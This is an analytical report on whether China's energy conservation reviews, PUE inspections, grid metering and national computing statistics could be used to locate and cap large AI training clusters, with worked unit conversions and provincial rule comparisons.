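# China's data center permits, power records and computing hubs as a register of AI training clusters

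## What a compute registry is and what China already records

A compute registry is a government's list of where large computing capacity is, how big it is and who runs it. The entries of most interest for artificial intelligence are training clusters, which are sets of AI chips linked closely enough to train one model together. China has not announced a registry under that name. It does have many records on data centers, though officials created nearly all of them for other purposes. A large data center there needs approval of its energy use before construction starts (the energy conservation review, or *jieneng shencha*) and must stay within limits on wasted electricity. Since 2022, a national program called East Data West Computing has also steered new sites toward eight regions, the national computing hubs. These measures were meant to manage energy and investment, but they also produced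 files that link a place and an owner to an amount of electricity.

Whether those files could serve as a registry depends on two tests. The location test is whether Beijing, meaning the central government, can find a large training cluster. The cap test is whether it can keep one below a set size. An old filing may be enough to find a building even if its power figure is years out of date. Enforcing a cap also requires a number that someone checks after the chips are running and an official with the power to act when a site exceeds the cap.

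A cap also needs a threshold, and the one already favored in Chinese statistics is 10,000 chips. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, writes in *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025) that pre-training a large foundation model takes a cluster of 10,000 high-end chips with computing power in the exaflops (an exaflops is a billion billion operations a second). Fine-tuning, running finished models, and training models of around ten billion parameters or fewer need only centers in the hundreds of petaflops (a petaflops is a thousandth of an exaflops). The threshold reflects current practice more than any physical limit, since a smaller cluster can do the same arithmetic by running longer.

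### Why a cap comes up at all

Calls to slow the most advanced AI grew louder in 2026. In November the US Representative Yassamin Ansari urged Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In September Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI risks. If the two governments ever limited AI training, each would need to know what computing it had at home and be able to show it to the other. Such limits are still some way off. The November agenda in Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a Chinese state-media account, covers grading risks, reporting incidents and widening international participation, but does not mention limits on computing. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings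 Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

The talks have moved in small steps. Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led a first AI dialogue in September, alongside trade talks in New York, according to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. The White House said the next meeting would come by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and Xi met that month at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, and Trump announced afterwards that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he gave no details. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the date of the formal dialogue. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still listed it as scheduled, and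 whether it took place is unconfirmed.

### Electricity as a stand-in for chips

A large number of AI chips in one place needs a lot of electricity. Nvidia rates its H100, the chip that analysts often use as a yardstick, at up to 700 watts, so ten thousand of them at full load draw 7 megawatts (MW), not counting the rest of the servers, the network and the cooling. An ordinary office supply cannot carry that, so the operator has to ask a grid company for a connection and pay for metered use. The grid company therefore has its own measurement of the site's electricity use, which it relies on for billing. Chips are harder to track because their owners can resell or move them, and an operator with smuggled chips has a good reason to leave them out of a declaration.

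Outsiders can also partly observe large sites. The International Energy Agency tracks purpose-built AI data centers by satellite, and its *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates that their capacity more than tripled in 18 months. A government with access to its own electricity meters is better placed to track these sites.

Still, electricity use is only a proxy for computing, because newer chips do more work with the same power. Analysts therefore convert different chip models into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing, and two sites with identical electricity bills can differ widely on that scale. A meter also cannot distinguish between training, answering users' questions and storing video. Idle chips draw far less power than busy ones, and CAICT found that use varies greatly between AI computing centers, singling out those that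 local governments and state-owned investment companies had built. A low electricity bill from such a center could mean that it has few chips or that it has many but uses them little.

A site's power supply limits how much computing it can run. A site with a 10 MW supply cannot run 100,000 H100s at full load, whatever its owner reports. Power figures are therefore more useful for capping computing than for measuring how much exists. But if the permitted megawatts stay fixed while chips improve, the amount of computing they allow grows with each chip generation.

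### The units

Chinese energy rules state a project's yearly consumption in tonnes of coal equivalent (tce). One thousand tce is about 8.1 million kilowatt-hours (kWh) when officials count electricity by its heat content. Officials also use another method, which counts the coal a power station burns to generate the electricity and more than doubles the tce for the same kWh. A tce figure is therefore of little use unless the reader knows which method was used.

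Dividing a yearly energy total by the 8,760 hours in a year gives the average load, which can be compared with a cluster's. For 1,000 tce, that is roughly 0.93 MW.

Some of that load goes to cooling and electrical losses rather than to computing equipment. *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* (Ye, 2025) defines power usage effectiveness (PUE) as all the electricity a data center uses divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. At the ideal PUE of 1.0, all the electricity would go to computing equipment. Capacity is measured in standard racks, each of which by convention represents 2.5 kW of equipment. A server with eight H100s can draw about 10 kW, so it counts as four standard racks even though it fills only part of one physical cabinet.

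The equipment in a small data center of 1,000 standard racks draws 2,500 kW at full load. Global Times (2026) reported from official figures that China's very large sites had an average PUE of 1.34 at the end of 2025. At that ratio, the whole site draws 2,500 × 1.34 = 3,350 kW. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, it uses about 29.3 million kWh, which an energy review would record as roughly 3,600 tce. Working backward, an official who has only the 3,600 tce and a PUE can recover the 2,500 kW of equipment and conclude that the site could power at most about 3,500 H100s. The true maximum is lower, because the other parts of the servers need power too.

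### Who holds the records

No single office has all of this information. The main holders are these:

| Body | Role | Records that bear on a registry |
|---|---|---|
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), with provincial and county offices | Planning ministry; oversees energy reviews | A project's location, investor and expected yearly energy use |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Inspects data centers' energy efficiency | PUE and electricity use at the sites it inspects |
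| National Data Administration (NDA) | Coordinates the national computing network | Racks, computing capacity and data from a monitoring platform |
| National Energy Administration | Regulates the energy sector | Electricity totals for computing, nationally and by hub |
| Grid companies, chiefly State Grid and China Southern Power Grid | Connect and bill customers | Metered use and connection size, customer by customer |

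Provincial governments divide these responsibilities in the same way. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) and the three other government bodies in the table sent their joint *Action Plan for Promoting Two-Way Empowerment Between Artificial Intelligence and Energy* (2026) to development and reform commissions, energy bureaus, industry departments and data departments in every province. Information about one cluster may therefore be split among four provincial offices, with the meter readings held elsewhere. Pooling it looks easier at the national level, because the energy and data administrations both come under the NDRC, which would need outside cooperation only from MIIT and the grid companies.

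Grid data are probably the closest thing to a live record. Shenzhen's data centers used 273 million kWh from May 1 to May 27, 2026, according to 陈 (2026), in *算力用电创新高 多地加码新能源,绿电直连新政开启消纳新模式*. That is an average load of about 420 MW, and the figure was public within days. The article also gives growth for one city district, Guangming (up 85% on a year earlier), and for Guangdong province's 307 data centers as a group. Someone has evidently already tagged these customers as data centers, but the tag does not distinguish an AI cluster from a bank's server hall.

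The grid companies also need to know about large sites early. According to am730 (2026), the National Energy Administration has urged them to plan ahead for computing's electricity demand, and they can hardly do that without knowing who intends to build what.

### The national totals

Two agencies published figures for 2025 within two weeks of each other. The National Energy Administration reported that the country's computing centers used 170 billion kWh of electricity, or 1.6% of national consumption, and counted 42 clusters of 10,000 or more chips. These figures come from 廖 (2026), *去年全国算力中心总用电量1700亿千瓦时*, a dispatch from the agency's conference in Shenzhen. The 1.6% share is consistent with the national total of 10,368.2 billion kWh given in China Information News (2026), the statistics bureau's newspaper. Using 170 billion kWh in a year amounts to an average load of about 19.4 gigawatts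 (GW).

The NDA's annual report on digital development, published in full on 8 June, gives the same count of 42 clusters. It also lists 13.73 million standard racks in use and 1.59 million petaflops of AI computing at 16-bit precision, according to the summary in 高 (2026), *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二*. An H100 delivers about one petaflops at that precision, so on paper the stock equals some 1.6 million H100s. This is a rough conversion of rated speeds and is little guide to how much the chips accomplish in use. The matching cluster count is perhaps more interesting for a registry, because it suggests that both agencies rely on one list. If so, someone in government has already identified which clusters have more than 10,000 chips.

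The rack count and the electricity use do not match. At 2.5 kW each, 13.73 million standard racks could hold about 34 GW of equipment. The average load of 19.4 GW includes cooling, and dividing it by a PUE of 1.34 leaves about 14.5 GW for the equipment, a little over two-fifths of the nominal figure. Timing must explain some of the gap, because the rack count is for the end of a year of fast growth while the electricity covers all twelve months. The agencies may also define a "computing center" differently. But underused equipment probably accounts for a good part of the gap, which would fit what CAICT found. Using the rack count to measure working AI capacity would lead to a large overestimate.

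Figures from different years are also hard to compare. The National Data Administration's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025) gave a headline figure of 280 exaflops for computing of all kinds, at 32-bit precision. The new headline figure is equal to 1,590 exaflops, but it covers only AI computing and is measured at 16 bits, so the apparent near-sixfold rise does not measure growth. Electricity estimates are inconsistent too. Ye collected figures of 200 billion kWh for 2020 from a state newspaper, 77 billion for 2022 from the government and 100 billion for 2024 from the International Energy Agency. Consumption almost certainly did not fall by three-fifths between 2020 and 2022; the sources were counting different things.

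Wang Hongzhi, the head of the National Energy Administration, forecasts that computing will use 800 billion kWh in 2030, about 6% of national consumption, and that its use will grow by more than 100 billion kWh every year. Reaching 800 billion kWh would require an average increase of 126 billion kWh a year. Officials expect national consumption to grow by about 600 billion kWh a year, according to The Standard's *A 5 second AI Video consumes 10 phone charges* (2026), so computing would account for roughly a fifth of new demand. Wang's forecast is twice the 400 billion kWh that earlier government figures gave for 2030. It implies growth of 36% a year, slightly below the recent pace in the eight hubs. Electricity use for computing there rose by an average of 39.5% a year over three years, and by 66.5% in Inner Mongolia, according to 王 (2026), in *去年我国已建成四十二个万卡级智算集群*.

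If the forecast is roughly right, much of the capacity a registry would have to cover in 2030 was not yet in service at the end of 2025. All the racks in use at that time, running at full load with a PUE of 1.34, would consume about 400 billion kWh a year. New or expanded sites would have to account for the other half of the forecast 800 billion kWh, and the large ones need an energy review before construction can start.

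## How a data center gets its energy approval

Most large data centers in China enter the government's records before construction starts, as a file in an energy conservation review. The national rule is NDRC Order No. 31, which took effect on 1 September 2025. It bars builders from starting work without an approved review and from putting an unapproved building into use, according to Lexis China's *NDRC Issues Measures for Energy Conservation Review and Carbon Emission Evaluation* (2025). The abstract in UNEP's *Decree of the National Development and Reform Commission* says the order covers all fixed-asset investment, including expansions and technical upgrades, so an AI cluster goes through much the same procedure as a steelworks or a shopping center.

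Each province writes its own rules for carrying out the order. Inner Mongolia's implementing measures (2025) took effect on the same day as the national order and set deadlines for most steps. The region is also a useful case because its electricity use for computing has grown much faster than the eight-hub average.

A proposed data center there with an average load of 20 MW would use about 175 million kWh a year, or roughly 21,500 tce by heat content. The tce figure determines which office handles the file.

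### Which office decides

Inner Mongolia has three levels of review and one level of self-declaration. The average loads below assume that the site runs entirely on electricity.

| Expected yearly energy use | Average load | Who reviews the project |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tce and above | 9.3 MW and above | The region |
| 5,000 to under 10,000 tce | 4.6 to 9.3 MW | The city (or league, as some prefectures there are called) |
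| 1,000 to under 5,000 tce | 0.93 to 4.6 MW | The county (or banner) |
| Under 1,000 tce | Under 0.93 MW | Nobody; the company files a declaration |

The 20 MW site needs regional approval, as would a cluster of 10,000 H100s running near full load. Each level of approval also has a coal threshold with the same numbers in tonnes, but this matters little for a data center that buys its power from the grid.

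For a new project, officials count all the energy the site will use in a year once it is running. For a renovation that leaves the location, the main process and the equipment unchanged, they count only the increase. An operator who adds load to an existing hall could therefore have a county-level file for a site whose total use falls in the region's tier.

If a single project spans two cities, the agency where the main works are located leads the review. If a company bundles several sub-projects under one name, each local agency reviews the part in its own area. A training cluster bundled this way across three cities would produce three separate files, and no office would have to combine them.

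The region can also take review powers away from a city or county that falls behind on its energy targets, lacks expertise or does poor work. Someone compiling a registry from old files would need to check which government held the review powers at the time, since the files for two similar data centers approved a year apart may be in different archives.

### From filing to decision

The company starts by registering the investment with the government. Approval (*shenpi*) is mainly for projects with government money, verification (*hezhun*) is for certain private projects, and filing (*bei'an*) is for the rest. The project receives a code that lets officials match its later documents. A private company needs its energy decision before construction starts, but a government-funded project needs it earlier, before the builder submits the feasibility study. A computing center funded by a local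 government should therefore appear in the records sooner than a private one.

The company next writes an energy report or hires a firm to write it. Either way, the company signs a promise that the contents are true and complete. The rules also forbid splitting or merging projects to escape review.

For a site of 10,000 tce or more, the company then submits the energy report, the registration document and its signed promise through the region's online approval platform. The city's agency uses the same platform to submit a formal request and its own preliminary opinion, so at least two levels of government have the file by this point. If the region lists the project as energy-intensive and high-emission, the city must also explain how well the project fits industrial and environmental policy.

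The agency has three working days to tell the applicant what is missing. If it does not, the application counts as accepted from the day it arrived. The agency then sends the report to an outside institution with technical expertise, which has seven working days to appraise it, not counting time the applicant spends on revisions. The applicant pays no fee for the review.

The agency must decide within 12 working days, and can take 10 more in a complicated case if it explains why. The measures do not specify whether the 12 days include the appraisal. Depending on whether they do and whether the agency extends the deadline, the process takes two and a half to six weeks, again assuming no revisions.

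In that time, the reviewers check whether the project complies with energy law, whether its main equipment meets compulsory efficiency standards, whether its energy-saving measures are workable and whether its calculations are correct. They also assess carbon emissions if the project could make the region's targets harder to meet. The amount of computing is not a criterion. A week is probably enough to find a mistake in a cooling calculation, but the reviewers are judging a forecast. The company may not have bought its chips yet, and it may not know how heavily they will be used.

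### After the approval

An approval lapses if construction has not started within two years. If the builder, location or scale changes before or during construction, the company has to apply to the agency again. The same goes for a change in the main production equipment, the energy-using equipment or the technical process.

That rule could matter a great deal for AI. Servers use energy, so replacing their chips with a newer generation is arguably a change of energy-using equipment. On that reading, a company that won approval planning to use one chip and then installed another would have to file an application with the agency. But the measures do not address chips, and a local official might well decide there was nothing to report if the building and its power supply stayed the same.

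Before the site goes into operation, the company must check that it matches its approval. This step, called acceptance, covers the process, the energy-using equipment, the energy-saving technology and the meters. If the site needs a trial run, acceptance should normally happen within six months of the trial's start. A company that builds in phases needs a separate acceptance for each, which would give a registry a dated record of every expansion. But the company writes the acceptance report itself and sends it in within 20 working days of finishing the check, for officials to keep on file. Officials also conduct random inspections, so a false report carries some risk. The measures leave the details of acceptance to separate rules.

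The last step comes closest to a registry. Officials at every level must enter approved projects in a regional database, the *ziyuan jieyue jiyue shuzhi pingtai*, or digital platform for resource conservation. They must also regularly collect data on the energy use, efficiency and carbon emissions of operating projects, and cities pass both sets of data up to the region. The database therefore holds both a forecast and later results for the same site. If actual use exceeds the approved amount by 10%, officials can order the company to correct it.

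In principle this meets the location test for any site that went through a review and provides part of what the cap test needs. Its weak point is that the measures don't define "regularly" (*dingqi*). Operators can fill a hall with servers in weeks, so a database that officials update once a year would show the change long after the training run had begun.

### What the file contains

Inner Mongolia's measures list eight parts of an energy report, from a project overview to the project's effect on local energy targets. They also attach the two-page form that companies below 1,000 tce fill in. For a registry, the useful contents compare as follows:

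| Question | Energy report (1,000 tce and above) | Declaration form (under 1,000 tce) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is building it? | The company that signs the report | Company name and social credit code |
| Where is it? | Project overview and site layout | Location |
| How big is it? | Construction and operating plan | Main works and scale; total investment |
| When will it run? | No such item | Planned start and completion dates |
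| What equipment will it have? | Process, energy-using equipment and meters | Main energy-using equipment and its efficiency |
| How much energy will it use? | Yearly total, sources, renewable share and supply arrangements | Yearly use of each energy source, in physical units and in tce |
| Which chips, and how many? | No such item | No such field |
| Is it for training? | No such item | No such field |

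The short form includes dates, which the list of contents for the full report leaves out, and is more precise about energy. It has a column for the physical quantity (kilowatt-hours for electricity) and separate columns for the heat-content and coal-burned conversions, so an official can see how the company arrived at its tce figure. The list for the full report doesn't specify such a layout, though any competent report would presumably show the calculation.

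A full report may still reveal something about the chips, because the applicant has to describe the energy-using equipment, and servers are the largest part of that in a data center. A careful author would list the number of servers and the power each draws, and perhaps the model. But reviewers mainly check equipment against compulsory efficiency standards, so they probably focus on transformers and chillers. They might accept an entry such as "2,000 high-density servers", which doesn't show how many AI chips there are.

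The report might also reveal a data center's computing capacity. It must state energy use per unit of product, such as a ton of steel, and compare it with national and industry benchmarks. The measures do not define the product for a data center, so some reports may use racks and others computing capacity. An applicant who chose capacity would have to include a figure in petaflops.

The NDRC or a province could add a line for chip model and quantity to the reports without rewriting the order, because technical standards partly determine the reports' format. Beijing, for example, has its own standard for writing them, and a draft revision is meant to replace the 2019 version. The applicant would still supply the chip figures, but officials would have a signed number to compare with the electricity use.

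### What the public can see

These files sit on government platforms. Inner Mongolia's measures require that the review process and its results be open to query and supervision online, but that does not mean that anyone can read a whole report. Whether any province has published the complete approval of an AI computing center is unconfirmed. The nearest public record is a list of random inspections from the capital, Beijing Municipal Development and Reform Commission's *北京市发展和改革委员会2025年第四季度固定资产投资项目节能审查双随机执法检查结果*. One entry concerns a computing park in Fangshan, a district in the southwest of the city:

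| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Project | Zhonglian Data Fangshan new computing industry park, phase two |
| Company inspected | Beijing Zhonglian Yuntian Data Technology |
| Inspection number | 364 of 2025 |
| Subject | Energy review of a fixed-asset investment project |
| Method | Online |
| Date | 2 December 2025 |
| Result | No violation found |
| Correction | Blank |

The entry shows an outsider who owns the park, which district it is in and that it has at least two phases. It gives no energy figure and doesn't describe the power supply, floor area or equipment. The inspection result is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because an inspector working online sees documents and perhaps data but cannot count servers.

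Such records would be hard to search by keyword. Besides the Fangshan park, the list includes a cloud computing data center and the expansion of a China Unicom communications hub, along with a shopping complex and a housing redevelopment. Only the cloud project has the Chinese term for "data center" in its name, so a search for that term would miss both the computing park and the Unicom hub. The Unicom project's title doesn't indicate whether the building will hold AI servers, ordinary servers or telephone equipment. Officials with access to the underlying reports would have to read them to tell what each of the three projects is.

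### The 500,000-tonne tier

Order No. 31 gave the NDRC responsibility for reviewing projects that use 500,000 tce or more a year, while provinces review those that use from 10,000 to 500,000, according to Climate Cooperation China's *Carbon evaluation added to energy reviews for investment projects*, a summary on a German-funded climate policy site. Under Inner Mongolia's measures, the national review applies only to projects in "key fields" (*zhongdian lingyu*), and NDRC policy defines which industries those are.

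It is unconfirmed whether data centers are among the industries in the national tier. Zhejiang's draft rules (2025) also refer to national requirements without naming an industry. According to China Policy's *carbon emissions to be included in energy conservation review system* (2025), the NDRC had not yet specified the detailed procedures when the order came out. In *Carbon emission targets to be a hard stop for new project approvals* (2025), the commodity data company Mysteel expected tougher entry conditions for steel, chemicals, cement and nonferrous metals. One would expect those industries to be in the national tier, but Mysteel was describing the order's likely effects, not quoting a list.

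For the ordinary tiers, officials convert electricity to tce by its heat content. For the national tier, they also calculate the coal burned to generate the power and use the higher result. By heat content, the 500,000 tce threshold equals an average load of about 465 MW, more than all of Shenzhen's data centers together drew in May 2026. Counting the coal more than doubles the tce, so the threshold falls below about 230 MW. A campus with an average load of 250 MW uses about 269,000 tce by heat content, which would leave its approval to the province, but more than 538,000 tce by the other method. If data centers are a key field, the NDRC would handle that campus's approval.

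The national tier would give a registry more than the project's own report, because the city must also submit an account of the wider industry, covering existing capacity, market demand and how similar local companies are doing. For an AI campus, that would amount to a short survey of the city's computing sector. The region would add its preliminary assessment, and the company would apply in parallel through the national investment platform and the NDRC's online service. Without the national tier, the region makes the decision, and Beijing depends on what the region reports.

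### How the national rules changed

The electricity threshold predates the current order. Under the provisional measures of 2010, a project that used 5 million kWh a year needed a full energy report even if its total energy use was below the general threshold of 3,000 tce. The NDRC replaced those measures in 2016 and has since revised the rules twice.

| | Order No. 44 (2016) | Order No. 2 (2023) | Order No. 31 (2025) |
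|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2017 | 1 June 2023 | 1 September 2025 |
| Provinces review projects from | 5,000 tce | 10,000 tce | 10,000 tce |
| Small projects escape review if they use less than | 1,000 tce and 5 million kWh | 1,000 tce and 5 million kWh | 1,000 tce and 1,000 tonnes of coal |

The 2025 order evidently replaced the electricity threshold with a coal threshold. Climate Cooperation China's summary gives only the tce and coal conditions, and Inner Mongolia's measures give the same two without an electricity threshold. The change fits the order's wider purpose of moving from controlling energy use toward controlling carbon emissions.

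Under the 2023 rules, a site that ran on electricity alone needed a review if it used 5 million kWh a year, which is only about 615 tce, or an average load of 570 kW. Now it can use up to about 8.1 million kWh a year, an average load of 930 kW, before it needs one. The old threshold caught data centers in particular, since they use a lot of electricity and hardly any other fuel. The change takes little away from a register of training clusters, because a site of that size can power only a few hundred H100s, and the company still has to file the declaration form.

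Raising the provincial threshold from 5,000 to 10,000 tce moved more reviews to cities and counties. A data center with an average load of 7 MW would have needed provincial review in 2018 but could be reviewed by a city in 2024. Central oversight of the largest projects grew again in 2025. Order No. 2 had left every review to local agencies and limited the NDRC to supervision and spot checks. The new order lets the NDRC decide the largest cases and refuse applications from provinces that are far behind on their targets. According to Climate Cooperation China, the order is also meant to stop county offices from approving energy-intensive, high-emission projects.

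Order No. 2 also required provinces to regularly send the NDRC their review records and the energy data of operating projects, which bears directly on the location test. UNEP's abstract of Order No. 31 mentions reporting obligations too, but does not describe them. If the old duty carried over, the NDRC already receives the material for a national list, at least for sites that the provinces have reported properly.

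Under the 2023 rules, a company that exceeded its approved energy use by 10% or more had to apply for a change, much as it would for a larger building. Under Inner Mongolia's 2025 measures, the same excess counts as a failure to comply with the approval. This makes the approved figure more like a limit, although officials still have to detect the excess.

### How provinces differ

Provinces have carried out Order No. 31 at very different speeds. Shaanxi issued its final rules in October 2025, seven weeks after the order took effect. Xinjiang was still consulting on a draft in July 2026. Provinces also differ in which office holds the files, so a registry would have to allow for that.

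Jiangsu's approach would suit a registry best. Its 2025 draft singles out data centers, "including intelligent computing centers", the Chinese term for sites built for AI. The province would review those using 5,000 tce or more a year, as it does for heavy industry. That would put the records of every site with an average load of 4.6 MW or more in one archive, already sorted by type. Whether Jiangsu adopted the draft is unconfirmed. In December 2025, the Beijing Municipal Development and Reform Commission proposed the same 5,000 tce threshold for city-level review, but for projects in general. It also proposed a carbon assessment of every project it reviews.

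Neighboring Zhejiang's draft instead kept the province formally in charge from 10,000 tce but entrusted projects between 10,000 and 50,000 tce to city agencies. The upper figure corresponds to an average load of about 46 MW, so a city office could approve a cluster with more than 10,000 H100s. The city would have to send the province a copy of each decision. Those copies would probably be enough to find the cluster, but the technical report and the people who had read it would be in the city.

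Zhejiang adopted new measures that took effect on 1 August 2026, according to the abstract in UNEP's *Enforcement Measures of Zhejiang Province for Energy Conservation Examination*. They divide reviews among national, provincial, city and county bodies by how much energy and coal a project uses. The abstract does not mention the 10,000 to 50,000 tce band, so whether the final measures kept the delegation is unconfirmed. It lists public disclosure among the subjects of the final measures. The draft would have required agencies to post review information on a government website for at least five working days before each decision, so outsiders could have seen a data center while its review was still open.

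Guizhou, in the southwest, divides reviews by department as well as by project size, with roles for the development and reform commission, the industry department and the energy bureau. For projects between 1,000 and 10,000 tce, the level of review depends on which office registered the investment. The records of two data centers of the same size could therefore end up in different archives because one company registered with a county and the other with a city. Guizhou does require applicants to state the phases of a project, which helps with AI campuses because the first approved building may be a small part of what the owner plans.

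Shaanxi's and Xinjiang's texts cover clusters installed in existing buildings, a common case in computing. In Shaanxi, a project that only involves buying equipment starts when the equipment has arrived and installation begins. Xinjiang's draft has a similar rule for projects without civil works. A company in either place therefore could not avoid review by arguing that it had built nothing, if the added load reached 1,000 tce. But leveling a site and connecting it to power do not count as construction, so an owner can lawfully finish the grid connection before the energy review is complete. In that case, the grid company's file is the older record.

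### Projects exempt from review

Three kinds of project need no separate review, and the exemptions are nearly the same in the 2023 order and Inner Mongolia's measures. The first kind is small projects, which still have a declaration form on the online platform.

Industries on an NDRC list of those with simple energy use and little potential for savings are also exempt. The list dates from 2017, according to a Shaanxi draft on reviews of whole zones. Data centers hardly fit that description, given how much of their electricity goes to cooling. Officials evidently do not treat them as exempt, since Beijing's inspectors were checking their compliance with energy reviews in late 2025 and Jiangsu wanted stricter reviews for them.

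The most important gap is the exemption for projects that involve state secrets. Climate Cooperation China's English summary says it covers projects "related to national security", which sounds broader than the Chinese texts. Both the 2023 order and Inner Mongolia's measures refer to state secrets (*guojia mimi*). Under Inner Mongolia's measures, only a body with the legal power to classify information can decide what is secret and at what level, so a company cannot skip the review by calling its own cluster sensitive.

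The owner of a project that qualifies writes no energy report and receives no review decision. Inner Mongolia also excuses secret projects from filing the declaration form and from reporting their energy use on the online platform, both of which it requires of even the smallest ordinary site. Military projects may not fall under these rules at all, because the measures apply only to investments that civilian investment authorities manage. The ministry that oversees energy reviews could therefore have complete files on every commercial cluster in the region and none on a secret cluster there.

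Industrial zones offer a simpler route, but not an exemption. Once a zone has been reviewed as a whole, companies inside it can promise to meet set conditions instead of undergoing an individual assessment. In Inner Mongolia, this does not apply to projects that the region or the NDRC must review, so a data center of 10,000 tce or more still needs its own decision. A data center with an average load of 5 MW could go ahead on a promise, and officials would not check that promise against the actual equipment until acceptance.

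## Limits on power usage effectiveness and how they are inspected

Energy reviews take place before a data center opens. Once it is running, MIIT's inspectors check how much electricity it uses for things other than computing. They measure this with power usage effectiveness (PUE), the whole site's electricity use divided by that of its computing equipment.

The table compares two sites whose computing equipment draws a steady 10 MW.

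| | PUE of 1.2 | PUE of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing equipment | 10 MW | 10 MW |
| Cooling, electrical losses and everything else | 2 MW | 5 MW |
| Whole site | 12 MW | 15 MW |
| Electricity per year | 105 million kWh | 131 million kWh |
| The same in tce, by heat content | About 12,900 | About 16,100 |

The less efficient site uses an extra 26 million kWh a year for the same computing.

A stricter PUE limit lets more computing fit under a fixed power cap. Suppose a company has approval for an average load of 15 MW and runs at a PUE of 1.5. If better cooling lowers the PUE to 1.2, the same 15 MW can supply 12.5 MW of computing equipment instead of 10 MW. At about 10 kW for a server with eight H100s, the site goes from 8,000 chips to 10,000, ignoring network equipment, and its electricity bill stays the same. A cap written in megawatts would therefore work better if it applied to the computing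 equipment alone.

### The limits

The national targets come from *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划* (2024), an action plan for greener data centers that the NDRC, MIIT, the National Energy Administration and the NDA jointly carry out. Beijing has an additional limit for existing sites.

| What it covers | PUE | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| New, rebuilt or expanded large and very large sites | 1.25 or less | 2024 action plan |
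| Data center projects in the national computing hubs | 1.2 or less | 2024 action plan |
| National average | Below 1.5 | 2024 action plan |
| Existing sites in Beijing using at least 5 million kWh a year | 1.35 or less | City standard of 2023 |

The national targets were due by the end of 2025. For 2030, the plan calls for an "internationally advanced" average but gives no number. The government may have issued new figures since then, but this is unconfirmed. Reviewers may well still be applying the limits of 1.25 and 1.2 for new sites, because the plan sets them out alongside its instructions on energy reviews.

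Uptime Institute's *China* (2025), a briefing from a data center advisory firm, gives limits of 1.3 for new large sites and 1.25 for those in the hubs, but the action plan's own text has stricter numbers.

Under *北京市存量数据中心优化工作方案*, Beijing's plan for existing data centers, officials regularly update a ledger of the sites that the city's limit covers. They watch sites with a power usage effectiveness above 1.35 most closely and planned to charge them more for electricity from 2026. The plan also encourages owners of large older data centers to convert them into AI computing centers. If the ledger recorded those conversions, it would show which older sites had become AI computing centers.

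The action plan also requires provincial energy officials to survey the electricity use and main equipment of all data centers in their area, and it calls for standards on energy efficiency per unit of computing. Officials would need to know a site's computing capacity to apply such a standard, which they do not need for PUE.

### The mandatory national standard

The mandatory standard GB 40879, in effect since 1 November 2022, sets the technical rules. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Maximum allowable values of energy efficiency and energy efficiency grades* (2021) is an English version. A standards seller's page, *GB 40879-2021 PDF English*, still listed the 2021 version as valid in October 2025. It is unconfirmed whether a newer version has since replaced it. The standard sorts data centers into grades, and Uptime Institute reports that current policy calls for grade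 2 or better, a PUE of 1.3 or less.

The standard covers new, rebuilt and expanded data centers. A site counts as expanded if its owner adds cabinets or raises their power use to increase capacity. Replacing ordinary servers with AI servers would often count as expansion under this definition, whereas Inner Mongolia's energy review rules leave that case open. Small "edge" sites close to users are exempt if they have no more than 100 standard racks (250 kW of equipment, or enough for about 200 H100s).

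A data center qualifies for a grade only if both its design PUE and its measured PUE meet that grade's limit. The measured PUE must also be less than 1.05 times the design value. A site designed for 1.2 must therefore have a measured PUE below 1.26, which discourages companies from overstating a building's efficiency at the design stage.

Companies can measure PUE over a whole year or estimate it from shorter tests. The estimate uses five reference conditions, each standing for a range of outdoor temperatures. Technicians measure power for at least 12 hours at a time while cooling and computing are stable. They then work out the year's electricity as follows:

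Yearly electricity = 8,760 × (P₁T₁ + P₂T₂ + P₃T₃ + P₄T₄ + P₅T₅)

P is the power drawn in each climate range, and T is the share of the year that the local climate spends in that range. PUE is the sum for the whole site divided by the sum for the computing equipment. With two ranges, a site with 10 MW of computing equipment might draw 11.5 MW for the cooler 60% of the year and 13 MW for the rest. Its average would be 12.1 MW and its PUE 1.21.

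Short tests like these are reasonable for judging a cooling system but less useful for a registry, because the servers may be busier or quieter during the rest of the year. MIIT's inspectors use a full year of readings.

### How an inspection works

MIIT's *数据中心能效专项监察工作手册* (2024), a manual for provincial and local officials, sets out the inspection procedure. It covers large and very large data centers, which have at least 3,000 standard racks, or 7.5 MW of equipment. It also covers smaller ones on the government's lists of major energy users, and suggests including those that use at least 10 million kWh a year. That threshold equals an average load of 1.1 MW, enough to supply roughly 700 H100s at a PUE of 1.34.

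The company first inspects itself and fills in a set of forms, separately for each data center it owns. The forms ask for much more than a PUE calculation would need:

- the site's name, address and owner, with a floor plan
- whether the owner uses the racks itself, rents them out or sells computing services
- how many racks it has installed, their total design power and how many are in use
- how many computing devices it has, and what share are CPU servers or GPU servers
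- what the site is for, with AI training and AI inference (running finished models) among the suggested answers
- which substations supply it, at what voltage and through how many transformers of what size

The fields for server type and purpose fill the biggest gap in the energy review files, whose required contents mention neither chips nor training. The answers could still be vague, because a company could choose "mixed", one of the suggested purposes, for a site that spends most of its time on training. The forms have no field for tenants, so a landlord can complete them without naming the AI developer that rents the building. The equipment form asks for models, quantities and rated power, but a company might list only its chillers and transformers.

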